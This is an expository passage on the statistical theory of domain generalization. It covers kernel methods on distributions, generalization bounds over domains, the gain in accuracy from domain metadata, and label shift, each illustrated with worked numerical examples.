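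The two-domain example shows the last effect even for a fixed predictor. The threshold at −1 has an average error of 23.9%, all of it from the domain centred on +1. If each of 200,000 training points came from a freshly drawn domain, the training error would typically be within 0.1 percentage points of that average. With 20 domains of 10,000 points each, the training error depends almost entirely on how many of the 20 are centred on +1. That number has a mean of ten and a standard deviation of 2.2, so the training error is typically off by 5.3 percentage points.

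### The repair: one domain counts as one observation

Blanchard and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming independence only between domains. They treat the entire unlabelled sample as a single input and its list of labels as a single output. Let L(S_i, f) be the average loss of f on the sample S_i of domain i. The training error is then

R̂(f) = (1/N) Σ_i L(S_i, f),

where N is the number of domains. Under the agnostic model, this is an average of N independent quantities with expected value R_n(f), whatever dependence there is inside each sample.

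As in the classical bound, the guarantee must cover every f in a class F at once. The proof has three steps:

1. If losses lie between 0 and B, replacing one whole domain changes the training error by at most B/N. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent quantities, then implies that the largest gap between R̂(f) and R_n(f) is unlikely to be much above its expected value.
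2. To bound that expected value, multiply each domain's loss by a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how large the best f in F can make the sum. A class that can follow random signs closely can also fit noise. This measure of flexibility is called Rademacher complexity.
3. Replace each domain's average loss by the loss on one random point (X_i, Y_i) from its sample. By Jensen's inequality this can only make the quantity larger.

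The result is Theorem 5 of the 2021 paper. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

|R̂(f) − R_n(f)| ≤ (2/N) · E[ sup_F | Σ_i σ_i ℓ( f(P̂_i, X_i), Y_i ) | ] + B √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

This is the usual Rademacher bound for N independent examples, where each example is a sample together with one point from it. The bound does not depend on the number of points per domain, because step 3 discards any gain from averaging within a domain. For a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 5%, the last term alone is 27 percentage points with 20 domains, and reducing it to one percentage point requires about 15,000 domains.

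### Building a kernel on distributions

The bound still requires a suitable class of functions f(P, x), which Blanchard and colleagues construct with kernels. A kernel k(u, v) is a similarity score that works like an inner product between two objects. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²) is 1 when two numbers are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

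Kernel methods predict with weighted sums of similarities to training examples, f(u) = Σ a_i k(u_i, u). Such functions have a norm ‖f‖, and a small norm means that f varies slowly. The objects need not be numbers, so the same method works for extended inputs once there is a similarity score for them. The algorithm then minimises

(1/N) Σ_i L(S_i, f) + λ‖f‖²,

where λ sets the penalty for complicated functions. With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f), where the two labels are −1 and +1, this is a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and existing software can solve it.

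**Embedding a distribution.** Start with a kernel k′ on inputs and define

Ψ(P) = E[ k′(X, ·) ], with X drawn from P.

For a sample, this amounts to placing a small bump on every observed point and averaging the bumps. With a Gaussian k′ the result is a smoothed histogram, and two different distributions never have the same embedding. A simpler choice such as k′(x, x′) = x·x′ would retain only the mean. The inner product of two embeddings is

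⟨Ψ(P̂), Ψ(P̂′)⟩ = (1/nn′) Σ_i Σ_j k′(X_i, X′_j),

the average similarity between a point from one domain and a point from the other. For the two-domain example and a Gaussian k′ of width 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within a domain and 0.296 between the domains.

**Why this inner product is not enough.** We could use the inner product itself as the kernel on distributions, but every function built from it is linear in P. If M is an equal mixture of distributions A and B, then for any fixed x,

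f(M, x) = ½ f(A, x) + ½ f(B, x).

Suppose A and B are the two domains in the example, and a mixed sample indicates contamination, so every reading in it counts as negative. A reading of 2 is positive in both pure domains. If a function is linear in P and classifies this reading correctly in both, it is positive at A and B, so it is also positive at their mixture M, where the answer should be negative. The original example does not show this problem because its rule, "x minus the mean of P", is linear in P.

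**A second kernel on the embeddings.** Blanchard and colleagues therefore apply another, non-linear kernel to the embeddings, such as

k_P(P, P′) = exp( −‖Ψ(P) − Ψ(P′)‖² / 2σ_P² ).

The squared distance between the two embeddings in the example is 0.562. The similarity of the domains is 0.76 with σ_P = 1 and 0.04 with σ_P = 0.3.

**The product kernel.** The similarity of two extended inputs is the product of the two similarities:

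k( (P, x), (P′, x′) ) = k_P(P, P′) · k_X(x, x′).

A training example now has a large influence only if both its input and its domain resemble the new ones. The resulting predictor for an input x in a test domain is

f(P̂_T, x) = Σ_i Σ_j α_ij Y_ij · k_P(P̂_i, P̂_T) · k_X(X_ij, x).

This predictor is a weighted vote of the labelled points, with weights α_ij from training, and the unlabelled test sample determines how much each training domain counts. If σ_P = 0.3 in the two-domain example, the labelled points from the wrong centre have 4% of the influence they would have under pooling. This down-weighting helps when the labelling rule depends on the centre. In the covariate-shift version it would waste half of the training data, so σ_P has to be chosen using the labels. Blanchard and colleagues did this by cross-validation in 2021.

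### Pooled and separate training as special cases

Other choices of k_P reproduce familiar methods. Let k_P equal 1 when two distributions are identical and a constant τ when they differ.

With τ = 1 the kernel ignores P, so the method reduces to pooled training when all samples have the same size. When sizes differ, the formula above still gives each domain equal weight, so a patient with 100,000 cells counts as much as one with 10,000, whereas pooling would give the first patient ten times as much weight.

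With τ = 0, the algorithm trains a separate classifier for each training domain. A new domain has zero similarity to all of the training domains, so f is zero everywhere on it and gives no prediction.

Values of τ between 0 and 1 give a standard form of multi-task learning, in which each training domain has its own classifier but also uses data from the others. This doesn't help with a new domain either, because its similarity to every training domain is the same constant τ, so its input distribution has no effect on the relative weights. A predictor can adapt to a new domain only if k_P measures *how similar* two distributions are.

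### Making the method fast enough

The kernel method requires the similarity of every pair of training points, and standard solvers take time that scales between (Nn)² and (Nn)³. Twenty patients with 10,000 cells each give 40 billion ordered pairs. Blanchard and colleagues reduce the computation with random Fourier features, which replace a Gaussian kernel with an inner product of short vectors.

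The random-feature approximation computes cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) for each input x at a number of random frequencies w, then averages the results over each domain to give one vector of fixed length. It appends this vector to each x in the domain and applies a second round of random features to the combined vector. A linear classifier trained on these features approximates the full method, and its training time is proportional to Nn. The probability that the kernel error exceeds a given size falls exponentially with the number of features, but the paper does not prove a bound on the risk of the resulting classifier. Neural versions of the method learn the features they average instead of drawing them at random.

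### The kernel bound

With the kernel in place, the abstract bound becomes explicit. For every f with norm at most R, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Corollary 16 of the 2021 paper gives

|R̂(f) − R_∞(f)| ≤ C₁ ( √ln(1/δ) + 2 ) / √N + C₂ / n^(α/2).

C₁ and C₂ depend on R, the kernels and the loss. The term with N is the price of having few domains, and the term with n is the price of estimating each P from a sample. The latter follows from a chain of estimates:

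1. The embedding of a sample of n points differs from the embedding of the true distribution by at most a constant times 1/√n on average, like any average of n independent quantities.
2. Passing the embeddings through the second kernel turns a distance d into at most a constant times d^α. The exponent α is between 0 and 1. It equals 1 for the Gaussian-like kernel and can be lower for rougher kernels.
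3. The output of f therefore changes by at most R times a constant times n^(−α/2), and the loss changes at a limited rate with the output.

With the hinge loss and Gaussian kernels of width 1, the constants are C₁ = 1 + R and C₂ = 2R. For R = 1, δ = 5%, 20 domains and 10,000 points in each, the domain term is 1.67 and the sample term is 0.02. The zero function has a hinge loss of 1, so the bound is vacuous at these values. Reducing the domain term to 0.1 would take about 5,600 domains. Few medical datasets contain that many patients, so in practice the bound is useful for comparing its terms.

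The original bound of Blanchard and colleagues from 2011 has a slightly different sample term. Constants and the confidence level aside, it is

(log N / n)^(α/2) + 1/√N.

The extra log N arises because the older proof required all N estimated distributions to be accurate at once, and the worst of many estimates is less accurate than a typical one. The 2021 proof needs them to be accurate only on average. For 20 domains of 10,000 points each, the extra factor raises the term from 0.010 to 0.017, which is a small difference next to a domain term of 0.22. It matters more for the asymptotic theory, where the older result did not allow N to grow faster than some power of n.

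*A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues, 2019) extends the 2011 bound to problems with more than two labels. For common losses, such as the multinomial logistic loss, the new bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes, as the best single-domain bounds do. The proof also separates out the error from having finitely many labelled points in the given domains. Ignoring logarithms, this error falls as 1/√(Nn). In the running case it is 0.002, the same as for 200,000 independent points, and it is the smallest of the three errors.

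From these rates, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that when α = 1 and domains have far more points than there are domains, one can keep a random subsample of only about N points per domain without much loss. For 20 patients, that means 20 cells each, or 400 instead of 200,000, which would make a solver with quadratic running time 250,000 times faster. Blanchard and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies to the test sample. But the argument compares two upper bounds, and the sample term looks harmless only because the domain term is so large. A small test sample can still make predictions substantially worse.

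### What it costs to estimate P in the two-domain example

Suppose the predictor has learned the rule "is x above the mean of P?" but has only n unlabelled points from the new domain. It uses their average, M, as the threshold. If the domain's centre is a, the predictor misclassifies a new input X exactly when X falls between a and M.

Both U = X − a and V = √n(M − a) are standard normal, and they are independent. The pair (U, V) is therefore equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin of a plane. An error occurs when U lies between 0 and V/√n, which describes two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1/√n). Their share of the full circle is

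error = arctan(1/√n) / π.

| Unlabelled points n | Threshold at the sample mean | Threshold at −1 or +1, by the sign of the sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 7.0% | below 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.2% | below 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | below 0.001% |

The best fixed predictor errs on 13.6% of inputs and needs no unlabelled data. Thresholding at the sample mean does worse with four points and slightly better with five. With a large sample of n points, its error is close to 1/(π√n), so it falls at the same rate as the sample term in the kernel bound with α = 1. Reaching 1% error takes about 1,000 points. The reduction described above would allow a test sample of 20 points instead of 10,000, but this would raise the error from 0.3% to 7.0%.

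These figures are for an input outside the sample. The finite-sample risk R_n counts errors on the sample's own points, where the rule needs one more point for the same accuracy. This is because an input is above the average of a sample that includes it exactly when it is above the average of the other n − 1 points, so only those points are useful for estimating the threshold. Under R_n, the rule needs six points to beat the best fixed predictor.

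The last column shows a better rule for this particular μ. Because only two centres exist, the rule uses the sample to decide which one is present and doesn't need to locate it precisely. With four points, it picks the wrong centre 2.3% of the time, and when it does, it mislabels 47.7% of inputs, so its overall error is 1.1%. If centres could lie anywhere on the line, with no location favoured, no rule could beat the sample mean. The number of unlabelled points a predictor needs therefore depends on how much the domains vary, which can be learned only from the training domains.

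### Consistency without assumptions about μ

A learning method is consistent if its risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the amount of data grows. Consistency requires a function class rich enough to approximate the best f(P, x), whatever that function is. A kernel is universal if its functions can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the product kernel is universal if the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region and the component kernels are suitable, as Gaussian kernels are. The set of all distributions on such a region is compact, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of closed and bounded. The embedding Ψ is continuous and maps different distributions to different points, so a universal kernel on embeddings is also universal on distributions. The product of two universal kernels is universal too. The inner product of embeddings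 is not a universal kernel, because it gives only linear functions of P, which cannot approximate the contamination rule.

Consistency then follows in four steps:

1. The zero function has a training loss of at most some constant B₀. The algorithm does at least as well with the penalty included, so the norm of its solution f̂ is at most √(B₀/λ).
2. The kernel bound applies to all functions up to that norm. Its gap shrinks to zero if λ falls slowly enough, which means that λN/log N must still grow without limit.
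3. By universality, some function f₀ in the class has a risk as close as we like to the lowest possible one. As λ falls to zero, so does its penalty λ‖f₀‖².
4. Since f̂ minimises the training error plus the penalty, it is no worse than f₀ on that measure. The bound transfers this comparison from training error to risk.

The finite-sample risk of f̂ therefore approaches the lowest possible R_n as the number of domains grows, even if each domain has only a few points. For the same to hold for the idealised risk, the number of points per domain must also grow, but it can grow at any rate.

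This result requires no conditions on how the domains are related. It does not contradict the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, because those theorems concern the error on one fixed target, while consistency concerns the lowest *average* error that any f(P, x) can reach over domains drawn from μ. That lowest average can be high. If all domains have the same input distribution and half of them have every label reversed, the best possible f is wrong half of the time, and the algorithm converges to an error of 50%.

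### How fast the risk converges

Consistency does not determine how many domains are enough. The kernel bound limits the gap between training error and risk for functions of a given norm, but it does not show how large a norm the best predictor requires. In *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023) wrote that the rate at which the method of Blanchard and colleagues approaches the lowest risk was still unknown, and obtained a rate for a different algorithm under strong assumptions.

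Their algorithm first fits a separate regression function in each training domain. It then uses the N domains as training examples for a second regression, which maps the embedding of each domain's P(X) to that domain's fitted function. For a new domain, it computes the embedding and applies the second regression to get a predictor. The algorithm also allows a different kernel in each training domain. In the method of Blanchard and colleagues, every domain's predictor is a combination of the same kernel k_X, which may suit some domains badly.

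Holzleitner and colleagues assume that the map from embeddings to regression functions is linear, apart from random noise that is independent of P(X). Under this and other conditions, their bound on the excess of the idealised risk over its minimum falls as N^(−1/(1+c)), where c is between 0 and 1 and depends on the kernel and on how the domains vary. Going from 20 to 2,000 domains would shrink the bound by a factor of 10 if c = 1, and by nearly 100 if c is close to 0. The bound is useful only as a rate, since at 95% confidence one of its factors is about 1,750.

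Linearity excludes even simple cases. If centres can lie anywhere on the line and Y is 1 above the centre, the correct label for a fixed x jumps from 1 to 0 as the centre passes x. A linear function of the embedding changes smoothly as the centre moves, so it can't reproduce the jump exactly. Another condition is that errors in the fitted regression functions average out to zero across domains, which is why their bound falls to zero as N grows even when each domain has a fixed number of points. The separate fits use ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero, so this condition probably holds only approximately.

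## Theory: how much accuracy knowledge of the domain can add

Even a consistent method gains nothing from using P if the best f(P, x) is no more accurate than the best fixed predictor. Zhu and colleagues calculate how large the difference in accuracy can be. Their theory covers any domain metadata, such as a written description of the domain, a questionnaire filled in by an annotator or a set of unlabelled inputs. It assumes unlimited data and compares the best possible predictors at three levels of knowledge about the domain.

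### Three Bayes risks

Write D for the test domain and M for its metadata. The three levels each have a Bayes risk:

- R_input is the lowest error of any fixed predictor f(x).
- R_meta is the lowest error of any predictor f(x, m) that also receives the metadata.
- R_full is the lowest error of any predictor f(x, d) that knows the domain completely, including its labelling rule.

All three are averages over both domains and inputs. If the metadata are the input distribution P, then R_meta is the lowest possible value of the idealised risk R_∞ in the theory of Blanchard and colleagues.

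The risks always satisfy

R_input ≥ R_meta ≥ R_full.

The first inequality holds because a predictor that receives m need not use it, so every fixed predictor is among the candidates for R_meta, and adding candidates can't raise a minimum. The second inequality holds for the same reason, assuming the metadata contain no further information about the label once the domain is known.

In the two-domain example, with the domain's mean as metadata, the three risks are 13.6%, 0% and 0%. All three differ if the metadata is less reliable. Suppose each instrument has a tag giving its centre as −1 or +1, and 90% of tags are right. In the disputed strip between −1 and +1, the best predictor always follows the tag. Even near x = −1, the reading favours the domain at −1 by only 7.4 to 1, while a +1 tag favours the other domain by 9 to 1. The predictor therefore errs only when the tag is wrong and the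 reading falls in the strip, which happens in 10% × 47.7% = 4.8% of cases. The three risks are then 13.6%, 4.8% and 0%.

### Bounding the gain

The gain from metadata is R_input − R_meta. Write f_input(x) and f_meta(x, m) for the two optimal predictors. Metadata can improve accuracy only where these disagree, and how much they improve it there depends on how clear the right answer is. Zhu and colleagues measure this clarity by the margin,

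γ(x, m) = probability of the most likely label − probability of the second most likely,

where both probabilities are conditional on x and m. Their first theorem is

E[ γ(X, M) · 1{f_meta ≠ f_input} ] ≤ R_input − R_meta ≤ P( f_meta ≠ f_input ).

The proof compares the two predictors at one input x with metadata m:

1. f_meta chooses the most likely label given x and m, so it is right with the highest probability possible.
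2. If f_input chooses the same label, it is right equally often, and the gain at this point is zero.
3. If f_input chooses another label, that label is at best the second most likely. The gain is then at least the margin. It is at most 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities.
4. Averaging over all x and m gives the theorem.

With two labels, f_input's label in step 3 must be the second most likely one, so the gain equals the lower bound. The gain is then given by the |2η − 1| formula from the previous section, which Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, use for ordinary two-class problems. With three or more labels, the gain can exceed the bound. If the labels have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the fixed predictor chooses the third, switching to the first gains 30 percentage points, while the margin is 20.

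When the metadata give the domain's exact mean, the label is certain and every margin is 1. Both bounds then equal 13.6%, the probability that the optimal predictors disagree.

With the unreliable tag, the upper and lower bounds differ. The tag changes the fixed predictor's answer on 15.6% of inputs, which is the upper bound. The change corrects an error on 12.2% of inputs and introduces one on 3.4%, so accuracy rises by 8.8 points. This gain equals the lower bound because there are only two labels.

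### The guarantee under posterior drift

The theorem requires knowledge of both optimal predictors. Zhu and colleagues derive a simpler guarantee from their definition of posterior drift, which requires a margin of at least γ everywhere and a probability of at least ε that two random draws of metadata for the same input give different best labels. For every problem that meets both conditions,

R_input − R_meta ≥ γε/2.

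To see why, fix an input x and draw two pieces of metadata for it. The predictor f_input makes the same prediction for both, so if the two predictions of f_meta differ, at least one of them differs from that of f_input. The probability that the two predictions of f_meta differ is therefore at most twice the probability that a single one differs from that of f_input. Averaged over inputs, f_meta and f_input disagree with probability at least ε/2. By the first theorem, each disagreement contributes at least γ to the gain in accuracy.

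For the two-domain example with exact means, γ is 1. To find ε, let q(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) be the probability that x came from the domain at +1. Two draws of the domain given x differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and the best label differs between domains only inside the strip. Averaging over all inputs, with 2q(1 − q) inside the strip and zero outside it, gives ε = 0.182. The guaranteed gain is then 9.1 points, compared with a true gain of 13.6.

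| Quantity in the two-domain example | Metadata: exact mean | Metadata: tag that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error with metadata, R_meta | 0% | 4.8% |
| True gain | 13.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Probability that the optimal predictors disagree | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Smallest margin, γ | 1 | 0.098 |
| Variation in the best label, ε | 0.182 | 0.203 |
| Guaranteed gain, γε/2 | 9.1 points | 1.0 point |

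The bound falls short in the first column because of its factor of ½. At x = 0 the domains are equally likely, so two informed answers differ half of the time. An informed answer also differs from the fixed one half of the time, but the bound halves the first figure and so gives only a quarter. Near the edges of the strip, where one domain is much more likely than the other, the bound is almost exact.

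With the tag, the guarantee is much weaker because γ is the smallest margin anywhere. Just inside the strip at x = −1, a tag of +1 leaves the two labels with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and this one region determines γ. The first theorem avoids this because it averages the margin over the disagreements. The table also shows that a larger ε need not mean better metadata. The best label varies more with the tag than with the exact mean, but some of that variation is error.

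### When metadata gain nothing

The upper bound implies that the gain is zero if f_meta and f_input always agree. Zhu and colleagues call this condition a universal Bayes classifier, meaning that one function of x gives the best label whatever the metadata are. This condition is also necessary for a zero gain, except when labels tie, because any other disagreement between f_meta and f_input has a positive margin.

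Covariate shift satisfies the condition, because the labelling rule is the same in every domain, and so is the best label for each input. But a universal Bayes classifier can also exist without covariate shift, as with the message that was probably spam in both mailboxes but more likely to be spam in one. For example, an input might have label 1 with probability 0.6 in one domain and 0.9 in another. Predicting 1 is best in both, so if the domains are equally likely for that input, the lowest average error is 25% with or without metadata.

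Cai and Wei (2019) study problems of this kind in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, where experts label images more accurately than members of the public, but both groups are more likely to be right than wrong. Cai and Wei call this "posterior drift", although their model requires the most probable label to be the same in both domains. Such a problem would have ε = 0 under the definition of Zhu and colleagues, so "posterior drift" covers both problems where metadata must help and problems where they can't.

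This result is specific to the error rate. Suppose that in the 0.6 and 0.9 case a false alarm has a loss of 4 and a missed case a loss of 1. The best predictor then answers 1 only if the probability of 1 exceeds 80%. Without metadata that probability is 75%, so the best predictor always answers 0, and its average loss is 0.75. With metadata it answers 1 in the second domain, and the average loss falls to 0.5.

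*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the gain for any loss function as the lowest expected loss without the extra information minus the lowest with it. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor states a probability for each label, and its loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true label. The gain then equals the conditional mutual information between the label and the metadata given the input, which measures how much the metadata reveal about the label once the input is known. In the 0.6 and 0.9 case, the expected loss falls from 0.811 bits to 0.720, a gain of 0.091 bits. Metadata can therefore improve the stated probabilities even when they leave the error rate unchanged, which matters to a doctor who would treat a 90% risk differently from a 60% one.

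Whether the gain in accuracy is zero can even depend on how finely the labels are divided. Take one comment that two equally likely reviewers might attach to different ratings:

| Reviewer | Five stars | Four stars | Three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 80% |

"Three or fewer" is the best prediction for both reviewers, so knowing the reviewer adds no accuracy. If we merge four and five stars into one "positive" label, reviewer A is positive 60% of the time and reviewer B 20%. The best fixed prediction is then "not positive", which is right 60% of the time, and knowing the reviewer raises accuracy to 70%. The gain rises from zero to 10 points even though merging the labels discards no information about the reviewer, since each reviewer gives four and five stars equally often.

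Jiao and colleagues treat this kind of increase as a defect in a measure of relevance. They prove that with three or more labels, logarithmic loss gives the only measure without this defect, up to a constant factor. In the reviewer example, the gain under logarithmic loss is 0.12 bits both before and after merging. Zhu and colleagues' bounds are on the error rate, so they apply to one choice of labels.

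### Gains from a restricted function class

Metadata are also redundant if the domain can be identified from the input. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give two necessary conditions for a set of unlabelled inputs from a domain to add information about the label of x. The set must provide information about the domain that x does not, and the domain must still affect the label once x is known. These conditions are not sufficient in general, and added information need not improve accuracy. The 0.6 and 0.9 case can satisfy both conditions without any reduction in error.

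Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the input always identifies the domain. With probability p, greater than ½, the domain is 1. Its inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and labels are positive above 1. Otherwise the domain is 2, with inputs uniform between 4 and 6 and positive labels above 5. One function is correct for every input:

- negative from 0 to 1 and positive from 1 to 2;
- negative from 4 to 5 and positive from 5 to 6.

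R_input and R_meta are both zero, so metadata have no value for an unrestricted predictor.

If both predictors must be linear classifiers, the fixed one has a single threshold, and the best choice is 1. It labels every input in domain 2 positive, which is wrong half of the time, so its overall error is (1 − p)/2, or 20% if p = 0.6. A linear classifier that also receives the domain number m can use the rule "x − 4m + 3 is positive", which puts the threshold at 1 in domain 1 and at 5 in domain 2, and makes no errors. The metadata lower the error by 20 points because a fixed linear classifier is too simple to label both domains correctly.

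Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of benefit disappears as the function classes grow, provided that a universal Bayes classifier exists and the classes of fixed predictors can eventually approximate any function. They compare a sequence of increasingly rich classes of fixed predictors with a matching sequence of informed classes, whose predictors also receive metadata. Each informed class contains the corresponding fixed class; a neural network, for example, can ignore metadata by setting the weights on those inputs to zero. The informed class therefore does at least as well at every stage, but the lowest errors in the two sequences approach the same limit.

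The decline can be abrupt. In the example above, the lowest error is still 20% if a fixed predictor can switch its answer only once or twice along the line, but it drops to zero if three switches are allowed. In experiments with photographs and drawings, Zhu and colleagues also found that metadata generally helped large pretrained models less than smaller ones.

An improvement from metadata therefore does not by itself establish posterior drift. Müller and colleagues also warn that if the true rule is non-linear and the model is linear, domain information can appear useful even when it adds nothing to the best prediction. One check is to give the fixed predictor more capacity and see whether the improvement persists. It should persist under posterior drift, because R_input itself is higher than R_meta.

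### Finite data and uneven gains

All these results compare the lowest possible risks. A trained predictor must also learn how to use the metadata, and this can add more error than the metadata remove. Suppose there are 10,000 independent labelled examples, divided equally among 100 values of the metadata. A simple fixed predictor learns from all of them, with a statistical error of about 1/√10,000, or 1 percentage point. If the informed predictor fits a separate rule for each value, it has 100 examples per rule and an error of about 1/√100, or 10 points. The metadata would have to lower the Bayes risk by about 9 points for the informed predictor to match the fixed one. Sharing information between similar values, as the kernel on distributions does, reduces the added error.

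A large margin also reduces it. Massart and Nédélec assume that the margin is at least h for every input, a condition similar to the one on γ, and that the class contains the best predictor. If the class has VC dimension V and h is larger than √(V/n), the expected excess error of empirical risk minimisation on n examples is at most of order V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor. Without the margin condition, it is of order √(V/n). For V = 1, h = 1 and n = 100, these expressions equal 1 and 10 percentage points. A large margin therefore increases the gain from metadata and also makes the rules easier to learn.

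With finite data, knowing the domain can help even if it cannot lower the Bayes risk. Suppose three workers independently label the same image, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time each. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is less often than the first worker alone. A learner that knows who supplied each training label can give the first worker's labels more weight. Cai and Wei construct a nearest-neighbour classifier that weights two sources in this way, and prove that its error falls at the best possible rate.

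The theory also uses error averaged over domains, which can hide large differences between them. In the tag example, metadata reduce the average error from 13.6% to 4.8%. But for the one instrument in ten with a wrong tag, the error rises from 13.6% to 47.7%. The optimal predictor still uses the tags because its inputs don't identify which ones are wrong.

The optimal informed predictor never raises the average error for any value of the metadata, since it chooses the best label for each value separately, but a restricted model can raise it for some values. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained logistic regression models to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, with and without sex and age group as inputs. Adding these inputs reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and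 from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. They report that such effects also appear on test data.

They explain one cause with a constructed dataset of 101 people. All the young men and old women are positive, and all the old men and young women are negative. A linear model adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female. If each amount alone is enough to make the prediction positive, young women, who receive both, are also predicted positive. Adding age and sex to the model reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are young women, for whom the model without these attributes made no errors. A model with a separate term for each combination of age and sex would make no errors.

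Some applications need a low error in nearly every domain, which a low average error across domains does not guarantee. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many training domains this stricter goal requires.

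## Theory: when unlabelled data cannot reveal the labelling rule

Metadata can lower the best possible error from R_input to R_meta. With complete information about the domain, the best possible error, R_full, may be lower still. The difference, R_meta − R_full, is the extra error from not knowing the labelling rule. If the metadata are the input distribution P(X), this extra error depends on how much P(X) reveals about P(Y|X).

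### When P(X) is enough

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2021 that the cost is zero if P(Y|X) is a function of P(X) across the meta-distribution. This means that one map F gives the labelling rule F(P) of every domain with input distribution P, apart from exceptions of probability zero. The best f(P, x) then matches the best rule in almost every domain. The proof is short:

1. Take any f and any domain. Once P is fixed, f(P, x) is an ordinary function of x, so its error in that domain is at least the domain's own Bayes risk. Averaged over domains, the error of f is therefore at least R_full.
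2. If F exists, P and F(P) together give the whole joint distribution, so P alone determines a best classifier for the domain. Let f(P, x) be the output of that classifier. Its error equals the Bayes risk in every domain, so its average error is R_full.
3. Any other optimal f has the same average. It cannot beat the Bayes risk anywhere, so it cannot exceed it either, except in domains with total probability zero.

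At the other extreme, the labelling rule is independent of P(X). The average labelling rule given P is then the same for every P, so the best f is a fixed predictor that does not depend on its first argument.

### Same inputs, opposite labels

Suppose two domains are equally likely, and X is uniform between 0 and 1 in both. In one domain, Y is 1 when X is above ½ and 0 otherwise. In the other, the labels are reversed. A predictor f(P, x) gives the same answer in both domains because P is the same, so it errs half of the time on average, whereas a predictor that is told the domain can label every point correctly.

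A larger unlabelled sample does not help, because it only improves the estimate of P(X), which is the same in both domains. If a fraction q of the domains had reversed labels, the lowest possible error would be the smaller of q and 1 − q.

In practice the conflict may be partial. Imagine two equally likely hospitals with the same mix of patients, whose blood pressure readings are normally distributed with mean 130 and standard deviation 15. One hospital diagnoses high blood pressure above 130 and the other above 140. The 24.8% of patients with readings between these cut-offs get different labels in the two hospitals, so any f(P, x) is wrong about each of these readings at one hospital or the other. Its average error across the two hospitals is therefore at least 12.4%.

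Zhu and colleagues bound the cost for any metadata. Write γ_full(x, d) for the margin when the whole domain d is known. Their third theorem is

E[ γ_full(X, D) · 1{f_full ≠ f_meta} ] ≤ R_meta − R_full ≤ P( f_full ≠ f_meta ),

where f_full(x, d) is the optimal predictor that knows the whole domain. The proof is the same as for the gain from metadata, with f_full in place of f_meta and f_meta in place of f_input.

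All labels in the hospital example are certain, so every margin is 1 and both bounds equal 12.4%. In the opposite-labels example, both equal 50%. The bounds differ when labels are noisy. If each input in the opposite-labels example has its domain's usual label only 80% of the time, R_meta is still 50% but R_full rises to 20%. The two predictors disagree half the time with a margin of 0.6, so the bounds are 30 and 50 percentage points. The actual difference between R_meta and R_full is 30 points, because the lower bound is exact when there are only two labels.

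The theorem also shows that the condition of Blanchard and colleagues is stronger than necessary for the error rate. f_meta has the same error rate as f_full whenever the two agree on every input except ties, so P(X) only has to determine the best label for each input. If the two domains in the earlier 0.6 and 0.9 case share P(X), for example, no map F exists, but f_meta still has the same error rate as f_full.

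A learner cannot calculate these bounds for a new domain, because f_full depends on that domain's labelling rule. It can estimate them roughly by holding out a training domain, fitting a classifier to its labels, and comparing this classifier with an f(P, x) trained on the other domains. Frequent, confident disagreement would suggest that unlabelled data are not enough to reveal the labelling rule.

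### Label shift: a case where the condition holds

Blanchard and colleagues asked whether the kinds of assumption that researchers make in domain adaptation could close the gap between R_meta and R_full. Label shift is one that does. Let P₀ and P₁ be the input distributions of the two classes, the same in every domain, and let π be the prevalence, the share of inputs with label 1. Then

P(X) = (1 − π) P₀ + π P₁.

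If P₀ and P₁ differ, two different prevalences always give two different input distributions, so P(X) determines π. The prevalence in turn determines the labelling rule. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, writes this rule as

P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / ( 1 + [(1 − π)/π] · p₀(x)/p₁(x) ),

where p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the two classes.

Suppose inputs with label 0 follow N(0,1) and inputs with label 1 follow N(2,1). The mean of all inputs is then 2π, so half the observed mean is an estimate of the prevalence. The density ratio p₀(x)/p₁(x) is e^(2−2x), and the probability of label 1 passes one half at

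x = 1 + ½ ln( (1 − π)/π ).

| Prevalence π | Mean of the inputs | Best boundary | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.42 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 2.10 | 7.0% |
| 2% | 0.04 | 2.95 | 1.8% |

A boundary fixed at 1.0 has an error of 15.9% at every prevalence. At 10% prevalence, the correct boundary more than halves this error but misses 54% of the positive cases, because the common label has most of the weight in the total error. If prevalences of 10% and 50% are equally likely, the best fixed predictor has its boundary at 1.42 and an average error of 13.9%. The best f(P, x) has an average error of 11.4%, the same as a predictor that knows the domain completely.

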